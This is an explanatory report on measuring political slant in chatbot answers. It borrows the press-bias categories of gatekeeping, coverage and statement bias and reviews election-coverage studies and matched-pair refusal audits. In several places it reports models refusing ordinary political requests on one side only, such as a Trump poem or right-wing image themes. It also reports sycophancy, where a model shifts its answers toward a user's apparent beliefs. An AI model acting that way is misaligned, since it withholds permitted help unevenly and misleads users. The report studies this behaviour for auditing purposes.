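# Gatekeeping, coverage and statement bias in language models' answers on contested politics

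## The three kinds of press bias and how a model produces a political answer

A large language model is a computer program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce more text. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on these models. The models likely reach billions of people through chatbots, search engines, writing assistants and social media, according to *LLM Civic Discourse*, a research primer on how they discuss politics. Researchers therefore test them for political slant, a systematic lean toward one political side, whether or not the answers contain anything false. Some tests count the requests a model refuses, while others compare the length of its answers or score their tone, and it is not obvious how the results fit together. Communication researchers had a similar problem with newspapers and television, and many now divide press bias into three kinds.

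### Gatekeeping, coverage and statement bias

The usual version of the division comes from *Media bias in presidential elections* (D'Alessio and Allen, 2000), a meta-analysis of 59 studies of presidential campaigns that found little partisan bias overall. Gatekeeping bias is a preference for selecting stories from one party over the other. Coverage bias is an imbalance in how much coverage the parties get, and statement bias is an imbalance in how favourable that coverage is.

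Gatekeeping is the hardest of the three biases to observe because newspapers do not publish what they reject. De Smedt (2013), in *Modeling Creativity*, considered it infeasible to measure for that reason. One way around this is for researchers to submit the material themselves. During the 2008 American presidential campaign, Butler and Schofield, in *Were newspapers more interested in pro-Obama letters to the editor in 2008?*, sent letters to the editor to 100 major newspapers, some supporting Barack Obama and some John McCain. The papers showed more interest in the McCain letters, contrary to the common charge of liberal bias. They were also most likely to want letters for the candidate they had not endorsed, as one would expect if editors were trying to offset their own editorials. Researchers can also study gatekeeping through party press releases, because they can collect everything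 the parties sent out. *Partisan Bias in Message Selection* compared such releases with what the media reported in a general election campaign, and found that outlets instead favoured releases from the parties they were biased toward, most of all when the release was newsworthy.

De Smedt's own study of the Flemish press illustrates coverage bias. It gathered more than 68,000 online articles from January to October 2011 and compared each party's share of the articles with its share of the vote in the 2010 election. The far-right party Vlaams Belang received less attention than its vote share would predict in every outlet. The Christian Democrats of CD&V received more, but De Smedt thought this was partly justified because CD&V was running the interim government at the time. Vote share was therefore a debatable baseline for judging whether coverage was slanted. What to count is also debatable.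 *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (Spinde, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of pro-life and pro-choice positions on abortion, where one can compare the number of articles on each side, their prominence or their length.

Statement bias is about tone. Pew Research Center's *Newspapers* (2008) covers the front pages of 13 newspapers in the same Obama–McCain race and reports that they were more critical of McCain and more favourable to Obama than the media overall. This difference may not be slant, since a candidate whose campaign is going badly gives reporters more bad news to print. Similarly, De Smedt notes that when articles are scored by their adjectives, one may come out negative simply because it quotes the party's rivals. The definition also varies. D'Alessio and Allen summarise statement bias in terms of favourability in general, but a passage that Spinde and colleagues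 quote from them describes journalists "interjecting their own opinions into the text", which is narrower. The broader sense is more useful for chatbots, and open endorsement is its extreme case.

Parry-Jones (2026), in *Does Welsh media need a review?*, applied this three-way division to the political reporting of the news site Nation.Cymru, but measured only statement bias, reasoning that gatekeeping and coverage are difficult to measure with a single outlet. The difficulty arises because statement bias appears within an article, whereas gatekeeping and coverage bias mostly appear across many articles. A chatbot's user often sees only one answer, so the definitions of all three have to apply within an answer as well as across answers. For a model, gatekeeping bias is slant in which questions it answers and which arguments and sources it admits. Coverage bias is slant in how much room or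 depth it gives each admitted side, and statement bias is slant in how favourably it describes each side.

### Slant, error and contested questions

None of these biases requires a false sentence. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) opens with three reports of a 2003 battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra. Fox News led with American forces killing at least 54 Iraqis while fending off ambushes. The New York Times wrote of "as many as 54 insurgents", and added that Iraqis disputed the toll and expected anger against America to rise. Al Jazeera's first paragraph stressed that commanders had no proof of their claim and that the only bodies at the local hospital were those of civilians. The three outlets worked from the same facts, and Gentzkow and Shapiro attribute the different impressions to omission, choice of words and how much credibility each outlet gave the American military.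 Fox's flat figure could also have been wrong, since the death toll was in dispute, but correcting it would not have added the hospital to Fox's opening paragraph.

Error and slant also require different evidence. *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* (Nakov, Sencar and colleagues, 2021) cites a 1973 definition of bias as imbalance of coverage "rather than as a departure from truth". The definition's proponents noted that one can measure departures from truth only where an accurate record exists, such as a trial transcript. Showing slant doesn't require such a record, but it does require a pattern, because a single lopsided article or answer could be an accident.

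Whether an answer should be balanced depends on the question. How many people Texas executed last year is a question of fact. The state keeps a record, and a model that gives a different number is wrong. Whether to abolish the death penalty is a contested question, one on which informed people disagree partly because their values differ. Evidence bears on parts of it, such as whether the penalty deters murder and how often courts condemn innocent people. But two people who agree on all the evidence could still disagree about abolition, because one believes that some murderers deserve to die and the other believes that a state may never kill a prisoner.

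In practice, people dispute the factual parts too. Gentzkow and Shapiro describe a 1979 experiment in which Lord, Ross and Lepper asked people to evaluate studies of whether the death penalty deters crime. Participants found the studies that supported their existing beliefs more convincing and better done. Someone with good reason to hold a belief also has some reason to doubt a source that contradicts it, and Gentzkow and Shapiro show that the result fits this kind of reasoning as well as it fits stubbornness.

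Partisan disagreement does not reliably show that a question is contested in this sense. Who won the American presidential election of 2020 divides people by party, but it is a question of fact, and an answer that gave both sides equal standing would be an error. Many topics include both factual and contested questions. A chatbot's answer on immigration may include arrival figures, which can be wrong, and a view on how many people a country should admit, which can favor one side but cannot be factually incorrect.

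### From raw text to an answer

When a user asks a language model "Should we abolish the death penalty?", several layers of earlier decisions shape the answer. LLM Civic Discourse lists the choice of training data, the design of the model and its training objective, the later training in how to behave, the system prompt, and the software around the model.

A model first learns from raw text, including books, web pages, news and forum threads. At each point in the text, it predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more probable, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody supplies a view on the death penalty at this stage, but if the text contains three arguments for abolition to every one against, the model's predictions will tend to reflect that imbalance. Developers influence the mix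 by selecting and filtering the text. *LLM Civic Discourse* summarizes research in which models display an ideology similar to that of their developers, by region and by language, and suggests that subtle development choices might be the cause.

At this point a model only continues text, and it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Post-training, also called alignment training, teaches it to answer, to adopt a certain tone and to decline some requests. In a common method, human raters or another model compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A separate "reward model" learns from these choices to give each answer a score *r*, such that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its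 starting point.

This process can amplify small preferences. If raters choose an answer sympathetic to abolition over a neutral one 60 times in 100, the two scores differ by about 0.4. If the chatbot started out giving the two answers equally often and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the training optimum is to give the sympathetic answer about 98 times in 100. Real training may stop well short of that optimum, and developers can instruct raters to reward balance. Still, a model's lean may not be the same size as its raters' lean.

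The company decides what the raters should prefer, and companies have different standards of neutrality. The primer reports that Anthropic seeks "political even handedness" from its Claude models, while OpenAI wants ChatGPT to have no political bias in any direction and pursues this mainly through objectivity. Google's Gemini has reportedly been far more reticent than other models about political figures and elections. The primer also cites research in which optimizing models for truthfulness produced a left-leaning bias, so trying to reduce errors can apparently change a model's slant as a side effect.

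The system prompt comes next. It is a set of standing instructions that a company places before the user's message, often out of the user's sight. The company might tell the model to give several perspectives on political topics or to avoid those topics. A firm that builds a product on another company's model can write its own system prompt, so the same model may discuss the death penalty in one app and decline to in another. Changing a system prompt takes minutes and requires no retraining. Outsiders may not hear of such changes. Researchers who monitored models over time found that companies made unannounced moderation choices on politically salient topics.

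Some chatbots also search the web, retrieve pages, and add passages from them to the text the model reads before it writes. For our user's question, it matters a good deal whether those passages come from a campaign group, a victims' organization or a criminology journal. This is the stage that most resembles an editor choosing among stories. LLM Civic Discourse mentions some evidence that models may direct attention to dominant international news sites over smaller and local ones.

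The user's own wording comes last. "Why is the death penalty barbaric?" invites a different answer from "Should we abolish the death penalty?" Earlier messages also affect the answer, because the model reads the conversation so far. A user who has mentioned volunteering for an abolitionist group may get a friendlier account of abolition. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answer toward the user's apparent beliefs. The language of the prompt can matter as well. The primer reports stronger pro-regime bias when prompts are in the languages of countries with less press freedom.

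An outsider cannot tell from the answer alone which of these stages produced a political lean. Researchers can separate some of them by changing one thing at a time, for instance by switching search off, removing the system prompt where the developer allows it, or rewording the question.

### Matched pairs and model graders

A matched pair consists of two prompts that make the same request from opposite political sides, such as "Write a persuasive essay for abolishing the death penalty" and "Write a persuasive essay for keeping the death penalty". The researcher sends both and compares the results. Writing one essay and declining the other is a one-sided refusal. If the model writes both, the researcher can compare their length, quality and number of caveats. Butler and Schofield used similar logic when they sent letters to editors. The method depends on the two requests being equivalent,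 but prompts can match in grammar while the evidence supports the claim in one and contradicts the claim in the other. In that case, a difference between the answers doesn't prove slant.

Large audits produce more answers than people can easily read, so researchers often use a model grader, a language model that scores another model's answers against written criteria. One criterion might be "Does the essay acknowledge the strongest opposing argument? Score from 1 to 5." Older automatic methods counted words, with modest success. Spinde and colleagues review a test on German news articles in which the best of several such methods, a custom list of biased words, reached an F1 score of 0.31. A score of 1 would mean that the method found every biased passage and raised no false alarms. Language models are better at judging tone. Parry-Jones cites work in which they matched or beat specially trained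 classifiers, though they used much more computing power.

A grader may have its own slant, and human scores are an imperfect standard for checking it. Spinde and colleagues describe the "hostile media phenomenon", in which members of opposing groups each rate the same news article as biased against their own side. A grader that agrees with one group of readers may therefore disagree with another.

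### Where a chatbot differs from a newspaper

Editors decide what a newspaper covers, whereas a chatbot's user usually brings the topic. Much of press gatekeeping, the choice of which events become stories, therefore has no direct counterpart in chatbots. What remains is whether the model answers or declines, and which arguments and sources it uses. Measurement is easier in one respect, because the researcher writes the request and sees the refusal. This avoids the problem that troubled De Smedt, who had no record of rejected items. But a test is informative only if its prompts resemble what people ask, and *LLM Civic Discourse* calls for large studies of real use for this reason.

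Each answer is also private. De Smedt could download ten months of the Flemish press because every reader had access to the same articles. People outside the company can't collect what a chatbot told its users, so auditors mostly have to generate their own answers. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's economic model, news firms lean toward what their customers already believe, because customers take agreement as a sign of quality, and competition restrains them because a rival's report can expose a distortion. Privacy may weaken that check, since rivals can't see the answers a chatbot gives its users. A chatbot could also lean left for one user and right for the next, whereas a newspaper has to pick one lean for its whole readership. Those leans might cancel out in an average over all users, and an audit whose prompts give no hint of the user's politics could miss them.

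Finally, the same question can get different answers. A model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so a one-word difference early on can change the rest of the answer. Unlike a printed article, which stays the same, a chatbot has to be judged for slant on the whole range of answers a prompt can produce, and one try is a small sample of that range. If a model declines one prompt of a matched pair in one try out of five and always answers the other, a researcher who sends the pair once has an 80 percent chance of seeing no refusal. With ten tries, the chance falls to about 11 percent. The result holds only for the version tested, because companies keep updating their models and can rewrite a system prompt at any time.

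## What studies of election coverage found about press bias

Studies of single campaigns reach different conclusions about which party the American press favours. In the last weeks of the 2000 presidential race, George W. Bush was twice as likely as Al Gore to get positive coverage, according to Pew Research Center (2000). Four years later, 68 percent of newspaper stories about Bush were overwhelmingly negative, compared with 33 percent on network television, according to Pew Research Center's *The Debate Effect* (2004). Anyone who believes that the press leans one way can therefore find a campaign or a medium that seems to prove it. A meta-analysis guards against this by pooling the results of many studies.

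### Sixty years of campaign coverage

D'Alessio and Allen pooled 59 studies of presidential campaigns since 1948, and dividing bias into three types let them combine studies that measured the same thing. Coverage bias is the easiest to quantify, because researchers can count stories, measure column inches or time broadcasts. For statement bias, coders typically mark what the coverage says about each candidate as favourable, unfavourable or neutral. A good measure of gatekeeping bias would compare the stories an outlet chose from each party with those it could have chosen, but researchers rarely know which stories were available.

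D'Alessio and Allen found no significant bias in newspapers overall and virtually none in newsmagazines. Network television news had coverage and statement biases that they called "small, measurable, but probably insubstantial". Overall, they concluded that no kind of bias favoured Democrats or Republicans to a statistically significant degree (quoted in Poynter, 2016).

Pooling makes very small differences detectable, so a bias can be measurable but insubstantial. Suppose researchers examined 20,000 television stories and found that 51 percent were about the Democrat. If the networks were even-handed, chance would typically move that share about a third of a point from 50 percent, so a full point would be hard to attribute to chance. Yet a viewer who watched 100 of those stories would have seen about 51 on the Democrat and 49 on the other candidate.

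D'Alessio (2012), in *Media Bias in Presidential Election Coverage 1948-2008*, extended the analysis to 99 studies and again found no overall partisan bias. The book probably reuses many of the original 59 studies, so it is better read as an update than as independent confirmation. D'Alessio suggests that the total comes out near zero because news organizations are at once journalistic bodies, businesses, political actors and property, and these roles can push coverage in opposite directions. For instance, an owner might want lower taxes while the paper's reporters prefer the candidate who would raise them.

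Many individual studies did find slant. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, says some studies report a Republican bias, some a Democratic one, and others only a bias toward the front-runner, regardless of party. Favouritism toward front-runners could be strong in every campaign and still cancel out in a sixty-year average, because front-runners come from both parties.

### What an average hides

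To pool coverage studies, a researcher first puts their results on a common scale. In a two-candidate race, the simplest scale is the Democrat's share of the two candidates' coverage, minus one half. A newspaper with 530 stories about the Democrat and 470 about the Republican scores +3 percentage points. Larger studies then get more weight, because chance affects them less. If a second study found a Democratic share of 44 percent in 200 stories, and a third found 50 percent in 400, the three studies together would contain 818 stories about the Democrat out of 1,600, or 51.1 percent. Chance alone would typically produce a deviation of 1.25 points in a sample of that size, so the pooled lean of 1.1 points is not statistically significant. The same method works for statement bias, using each candidate's share of the favourable statements.

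Opposite leans cancel out when they are averaged across newspapers. If one newspaper gives Democrats 60 percent of its space and another gives them 40 percent, their scores are +10 and −10, and the average is zero. With 1,000 stories from each paper, neither score is likely to be an accident, since chance would typically account for only 1.6 points. A researcher can detect such leans by also averaging each paper's distance from an even split, ignoring direction, which here gives 10 points. Even fair newspapers would score slightly above zero on that measure, because chance would put most of them a point or so to one side.

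Newspapers covering the 2013 Austrian election leaned in different directions. *Partisan Bias in Message Selection* tracked which party press releases eight daily newspapers reported. The tabloids *Österreich* and *Kronen Zeitung* were more likely than the quality papers *Der Standard* and *Die Presse* to report releases from the radical-right Freedom Party. The two quality papers were the most likely to report releases from the Greens. Averaging over all eight papers would make both patterns harder to see.

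A pooled average also differs from what the typical reader saw, because meta-analyses generally weight studies by size or precision, not by the newspapers' circulation. If the paper that gave Democrats 60 percent had nine times as many readers as the rival that gave them 40 percent, the average across readers would be 58 percent.

Biases cancel out only if outlets lean in different directions, and in a market with a few chatbots, they might all lean the same way. The table compares the two newspapers above with three imaginary chatbots by the share of space each gives to the Democratic side.

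| Market | Democratic share in each outlet | Average share | Average lean | Average distance from even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two newspapers | 60%, 40% | 50% | 0 points | 10 points |
| Three chatbots | 57%, 55%, 58% | 56.7% | +6.7 points | 6.7 points |

Each of these chatbots is closer to even than either newspaper, but the chatbot market as a whole leans further than the newspaper market. A reader who dislikes one newspaper's politics can buy the other, while someone who switches chatbots gets roughly the same lean and may take the agreement between them as a sign that the answer is neutral.

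Whether news outlets slant in different directions depends partly on where the slant comes from. VoxEU's *Fair and balanced after all* distinguishes slant that reflects the agendas of owners, editors and journalists from slant that caters to readers' existing tastes. Slant that caters to readers should vary with the audience, so that papers in conservative and liberal towns partly offset each other. Slant that comes from owners and staff could point the same way everywhere if the people who produce the news have similar politics. Chatbot companies train their models on overlapping web text and use similar post-training methods, so the models could plausibly have similar leans, but this would need to be tested.

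Biases can also cancel out within a single outlet. A newspaper that favours the left on abortion and the right on taxes may appear centrist overall. The same is true of a chatbot, and an auditor who reports only one overall score would miss these biases.

### The stories that nobody sees

The press findings on gatekeeping are the least secure because researchers have no record of the stories that editors rejected. Suppose a newspaper runs 30 stories that help the Democrats and 20 that help the Republicans. Researchers can't tell from those 50 stories alone whether the paper favored the Democrats. If 60 stories that helped the Democrats and 40 that helped the Republicans were available, the paper ran half of each and showed no preference. If 50 of each were available, it ran 60 percent of the stories that helped the Democrats and 40 percent of those that helped the Republicans.

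Not knowing which stories were available to report also complicates studies of tone. Groeling and Kernell, in *Is Network News Coverage of the President Biased?*, warn against inferring bias from high levels of unfavourable news about a president. Determining whether the coverage was biased would require a record of the good news that went unreported.

There is some reason to think that bias might enter at this hidden stage. In *Perceptions of newsworthiness are contaminated by a political usefulness bias*, Pashler and Heriot found that people tend to judge stories as more newsworthy when they are useful to their own side. They point out that seeking comment from both parties to a dispute, a standard safeguard in journalism, does not address bias in the earlier decision to cover the dispute.

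One way around the problem is to find a case where the complete pool exists. According to Scientific American's *Going beyond Fair and Balanced*, Groeling did this with presidential approval polls and found selection bias in the results that television networks chose to run. *Partisan Bias in Message Selection* did the same with the Austrian press releases, checking each of 1,496 releases from the last six weeks of the campaign against the next day's articles. That made about 270,000 pairs of texts, too many for people to read, so the researchers used plagiarism-detection software to find overlapping passages. The software flagged 1,785 pairs, and human coders decided which articles had used the release.

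Most releases went unreported, and even *Kurier*, the newspaper that used the most, reported only 5.4 percent of them. A release's chance of being reported rose from 1.2 percent at a paper whose readers were most hostile to the party to 6.4 percent at a paper whose readers liked it best. This difference was about as large as the one between the least and most newsworthy releases (1.5 and 7 percent). The study measured readers' preferences but not editors', so it cannot show which of the two the papers were following. The paper also predicts weaker effects in the United States, where many local newspapers have no competitor.

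When no complete record of possible stories exists, a researcher can compare an outlet's coverage with that of other outlets. Ground News publishes a weekly newsletter of stories that outlets on one political side barely covered, and *Beyond partisan filters* used it in an experiment on whether such stories change readers' attitudes. Comparing outlets takes little effort, but it cannot reveal a story that all of them ignored. Similarly, comparing chatbots would not reveal an argument that every model left out.

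Hassell, Holbein and Miles (2020) created the pool themselves, as Butler and Schofield had done with their letters to editors. They invented a candidate for a state legislature, posed as a member of his campaign staff and emailed political journalists at newspapers across the United States, asking if they would like to interview him. Rosenberg (2020) explains in *Not fake news* that the emails differed only in a short biography at the bottom, which presented the candidate as a strong or moderate conservative or a moderate or strong progressive. The researchers randomly assigned each journalist one version. Because the pitches were otherwise the same and the researchers knew how many of each they had sent, a difference in reply rates would point to the candidate's politics.

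The three researchers had good reason to expect a difference. Good Authority's *Journalists may be liberal but this doesn't affect which candidates they choose* describes their survey of more than 13,000 political journalists, of whom about 13 percent responded. Among respondents who identified with a party, eight in ten were liberals or Democrats. The researchers also estimated journalists' politics from the accounts they followed on Twitter, including many journalists who had not answered the survey. By that measure, the average journalist was to the left of Barack Obama.

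Yet the candidate's politics made almost no difference to the replies. Strong conservatives were 0.4 percentage points less likely to get a response than strong progressives, according to the paper's main figure, which Rosenberg quotes. If journalists had no preference, a gap at least this large would turn up 87 percent of the time (*p* = 0.87). Liberal journalists did not favour liberal candidates, and papers in counties that had voted for Donald Trump did not favour conservatives. In a separate part of the survey, journalists chose which of two imaginary candidates for governor to cover. They leaned slightly toward Republicans, but the difference was not statistically significant.

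The experiment is strong evidence against a large bias and weaker evidence against a small one. A gap of 0.4 points with that *p*-value implies a margin of error of roughly five points either way, so a true gap of three or four points is compatible with the data. The experiment also measured only journalists' replies, and a journalist who agrees to an interview may never write the article or may write a hostile one.

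The researchers chose a routine pitch because they wanted a story that journalists had discretion over, Hassell told Rosenberg. Some stories are so compelling that everyone has to cover them, he said, and others are not news at all. The researchers ruled out inventing a scandal as unethical, although one might expect partisanship to show most in coverage of a scandal. Rosenberg raises a further doubt, using the media scholar Daniel Hallin's distinction between views that journalists treat as open to legitimate debate and views that they dismiss as deviant. Mainstream progressives and conservatives presumably hold views of the first kind, so even-handed treatment of them is weak evidence of how journalists treat people whose views fall outside it.

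An earlier account of what appears to be the same project reported the opposite result. In the abstract of a December talk, Hassell (2018) also described a large survey of political reporters and editors and an audit of the same people, but found that reporters were more willing to show interest in a candidate who shared their ideology and party. The researchers' later articles do not explain the change. The later result deserves more weight, since the abstract presumably described work in progress, but it is less settled than its *p*-value suggests.

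The same team also studied tone and found a small effect. They explain in an article for The Conversation that they estimated the politics of almost 700 newspapers and collected the available stories about Trump's first 100 days as president. Software scored each story's emotional tone from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. A newspaper's politics predicted its tone, but three example papers from the far left, the centre and the far right of the scale all averaged close to 50. Some of this similarity may come from the method, because such software scores the words in a story and not its attitude to Trump. An admiring report on his response to a terrorist attack could therefore score as negative.

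### Which kinds of bias move voters

These studies measure how much slant exists, not how much it affects people. Eberl, Boomgaarden and Wagner (2015), in *One Bias Fits All?*, investigated the effects during the same Austrian campaign of 2013. To relate people's party preferences to the biases in the press, they combined an online panel survey of 1,285 people with an analysis of 1,922 party press releases and 6,970 items of coverage in eight newspapers.

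They distinguished three kinds of bias, which differ slightly from D'Alessio and Allen's. Visibility bias concerns how prominent each party is, and corresponds to coverage bias. Tonality bias concerns how the press evaluates each party, and corresponds to statement bias. Agenda bias concerns whether parties appear in the news talking about the issues they prefer. If the Greens campaign on the climate but newspapers quote them mostly on pensions, that is agenda bias, even if the Greens get plenty of space and nobody criticizes them. Agenda bias is closest to gatekeeping, since it depends on which of a party's messages the press reports.

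Tone and agenda had substantial effects on party preferences, while visibility had no clear effect. People with less political sophistication and no attachment to a party were the most susceptible. Bias could also strengthen existing party loyalties.

Preliminary German results point in a similar direction. Schmitt-Beck and Staudt (2018), in *Media Bias and Voter Preferences*, linked surveys from the 2009 and 2013 federal elections to the content of television news and national newspapers on the day before each interview. Favourable statements had the expected effects, but Schmitt-Beck and Staudt describe the effects of coverage as partly implausible. Both kinds of bias influenced people's ratings of parties and candidates more than their voting intentions.

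One explanation is that attention can help a party or hurt it, as when a corruption case keeps the party in the news. Attention may also matter less when voters already know the parties, as most Austrians and Germans do, and could matter more in a crowded primary, where an unknown candidate first has to be noticed. Childress (2016), in *Study: Election Coverage Skewed By "Journalistic Bias"*, describes a Harvard report on that year's American primaries. According to the report, Trump's press advantage was an asset in winning the Republican nomination, though he might have won without it.

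This is a reason not to treat an extra paragraph for one side in a chatbot's answer as equivalent to a warmer description of that side. But the evidence that tone matters more than length is only suggestive for chatbots. The voters in these studies read newspapers or watched the news during a campaign, whereas a chatbot's user asks a particular question, gets a personal answer and can argue back. An unfamiliar ballot measure might also resemble the crowded primary more than a contest between well-known parties. If so, whether the model gives one side three arguments or one could matter a good deal.

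### What does not transfer to chatbots

The press studies are hard to copy mainly because most political questions are not elections between two candidates. In a two-candidate race, researchers can start by comparing each candidate's share of coverage with half, though half may not be the right standard. Even in elections, the method is harder to apply when there are more candidates. Speaking to Poynter about the 2016 Republican primaries, D'Alessio asked what a fair share of coverage would be among 13 people. Trump got more attention than any other candidate in either party for most of that campaign, which the Harvard report that Childress describes attributed to reporters' taste for a good story rather than partisanship.

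A user might ask a chatbot how a city should reduce homelessness and get five proposals: building public housing, relaxing zoning rules, expanding addiction treatment, enforcing bans on street camping and giving people cash. These proposals have no assigned party, so the auditor has to classify them. Zoning reform has supporters on both the left and the right. If the auditor counts it as left-wing, along with public housing and cash, and the other two as right-wing, the left gets 60 percent of the list, ten points more than an even split. If the auditor counts zoning reform as neutral, the other four proposals divide evenly and the measured bias drops to zero, even though the model's answer is the same.

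Jim Naureckas, the editor of the press watchdog FAIR, told Rosenberg that stories framed around the two major parties often leave out several other sides. A campaign study that compares Democrats with Republicans is not designed to detect the omission of positions that neither party holds. Chatbots may omit such positions more often than they favour one party, since people consult them on questions unrelated to any campaign.

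The statistics do not carry over directly either. D'Alessio's 99 studies covered 16 elections and the work of many editors, so no one newsroom's habits could determine the result. If an auditor collects 10,000 answers from one chatbot, they all come from the same model. A sample that large gives a precise estimate of that model's lean on the auditor's prompts, but no number of answers from one model averages over independent decision-makers the way a sample of newspapers does.

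Hassell, Holbein and Miles's method transfers better to language models than the meta-analyses' methods do, because it does not need a natural pool of stories or a long series of elections. Its counterpart for chatbots is the matched pair of prompts. Someone who had only surveyed the journalists' opinions would have predicted a liberal bias in their replies, but the researchers did not find one. Likewise, a political questionnaire alone cannot show whether a model that gives left-leaning answers treats requests from both sides equally, so it is worth testing the model's behaviour directly.

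## Gatekeeping bias in refusals, omitted arguments and chosen sources

A chatbot can withhold political material from its user in three ways. When asked whether to abolish the death penalty, it may refuse to discuss the subject. It may answer, but mention the risk of executing an innocent person and leave out the case for retribution. If it searches the web, it may also take all its evidence from abolitionist groups. Any of these is gatekeeping bias if it affects one political side more than the other.

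In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) call refusals "hard censorship" and silent omissions "soft censorship". They don't assume that either is intentional. They asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures, in up to six languages, and 3.3 percent of the roughly 156,000 responses were refusals. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often when asked about people born in Russia. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. Some refusals were error messages or stock phrases, which probably came from filters outside the model. Others were worded differently each time and more likely came from post-training.

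### How a refusal differs from a rejected story

Auditors can see every time a chatbot refuses one of their requests, but they can't see all the stories a newspaper rejected. They still miss refusals of requests they didn't think to make. Users also see when they are refused and can rephrase the request or try another chatbot, whereas a newspaper's readers don't know about a story that never ran. But someone who is refused an essay in favour of the death penalty can't know, without trying, whether the model would have written one against it. An omitted argument is much more like a dropped story, because nothing in the answer shows that it is missing.

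Refusing is not always a fault. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* that chatbots were recommending candidates to American voters before the November midterms. A model that declines to recommend anyone at least treats the candidates alike.

Refusals can depend on a prompt's language and how much background it gives, not just on political sides. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested models on questions from Swiss referendums in several languages, with varying amounts of background. Gemini refused 98 percent of the brief German prompts but only 13 percent when the prompt gave the full context. Extra context had the opposite effect on xAI's Grok, which refused 50 to 73 percent of the longer prompts in French and 22 to 27 percent of those in German, but under 9 percent elsewhere. An auditor who tried only one format could have concluded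 that each model refuses often or rarely, depending on the format.

### Overall refusals and one-sided refusals

The simplest measure is the overall refusal rate, the share of all prompts that a model declines. eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* reports that in Anthropic's own test of political even-handedness, Claude models refused 3 to 5 percent of prompts, Grok 4 refused almost none, and Meta's Llama 4 refused 9 percent. These overall rates don't show whether a model refused conservative requests more often than progressive ones.

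To detect a lean, the auditor has to keep the pairs together. Suppose a model receives 100 matched pairs, with these results:

| | Left-wing prompt answered | Left-wing prompt refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Right-wing prompt answered** | 85 | 2 |
| **Right-wing prompt refused** | 9 | 4 |

The model refuses 13 percent of the right-wing prompts and 6 percent of the left-wing ones, but this difference is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. The model treated both sides alike in 89 of the 100 pairs, so the whole difference comes from the other 11, in which it refused only the right-wing prompt 9 times and only the left-wing prompt twice. If the model had no lean, each of those 11 refusals would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 9 to 2, in either direction, would then be 2 × (1 + 11 + 55) / 2¹¹, or about 0.07. This calculation is the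 exact form of McNemar's test.

With 200 pairs and the same proportions, the split would be 18 to 4 and the probability about 0.004. A small test set can therefore make chance look like bias or leave a real bias unconfirmed.

Some of the best-known examples of one-sided refusal come from very few pairs. For *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (2025), Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel asked ChatGPT in early 2024 for images of 19 political themes, each from a left-wing and a right-wing perspective. It refused three, all from the right-wing perspective. Under the coin-toss test, the probability of all three refusals falling on the same side is 0.25. Still, two of the three themes concerned race and the other concerned transgender people, which looks more like a rule about certain subjects than chance. A single pair became famous in 2023, when ChatGPT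 wrote a poem about Joe Biden but declined to write one about Donald Trump. Brookings' *The politics of AI* confirmed the refusal in mid-April, but by early May ChatGPT would write the Trump poem.

One-sided refusals can also occur without any political lean. If a model refuses each prompt at random with a 10% probability, about 18 of 100 pairs will have a refusal on only one side. These should split roughly evenly between left and right, so the auditor needs to check their direction as well as their number. Sending each prompt several times also helps, because a random refusal usually won't recur.

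*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) measures direction as (*b* − *c*)/(*b* + *c*), where *b* and *c* are the numbers of one-sided refusals in each direction. The 9-to-2 split above scores 7/11, or 0.64, and an even split scores zero. The study tested 24 models on requests to gain power or take it from someone, swapping the countries of the people involved. When the two countries were on opposite sides of the rivalry between the United States and China, average refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points between the two directions. But individual models' one-sided refusals were more lopsided than chance would explain. Models with opposite leans partly cancelled each other out in the average, as newspapers with opposite leans do.

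The score doesn't account for the number of pairs tested, so a split of 9 to 2 gives 0.64 whether the test had 100 pairs or 10,000. It is informative only alongside the number of pairs affected.

All these measures also depend on what counts as a refusal. Martorell and colleagues count an answer as a refusal only if nothing significant in it advances the request, so a model that complains and then helps has not refused. Even with that definition, their human annotators agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Model graders also differ. In its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic compares Claude with GPT-5 as graders and suggests that Claude put more weight on whether the two answers had comparable substance. One grader could therefore accept a weak three-sentence essay for one side as compliance when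 another would not.

### Refusals about countries in conflict

Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) show in *Poli-Bias* how far the two refusal measures can diverge. Their test covers international conflicts rather than left-right politics. They wrote 61 scenarios in which one country violates international law against another, and swapped the countries to make matched pairs. In one scenario, Russian forces bomb an apartment building to kill a single suspected militant, and 106 Ukrainian civilians die. In the swapped version, Ukrainian forces do the same to Russian civilians. The model had to classify the act legally, rate its severity, defend the attacker or argue the victim's case.

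Seven models that anyone can download answered 600 pairs each about countries in conflict or tension. Two of them, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, refused almost equally often:

| Model | Answers that were full refusals | Pairs refused on one side only | Pairs refused on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.1% | 3.8% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 22.2% | 18.0% | 13.2% |

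The last column follows from the other two, since a pair refused on both sides counts as two refusals and a one-sided pair counts as one. When GPT-OSS-120B refused a scenario, it nearly always also refused the version with the countries reversed. Qwen3.5-122B analysed the reversed version in about two in five of the cases it refused. The one-sided figure combines refusals in both directions, so it shows that a model treated countries differently but not which country benefited.

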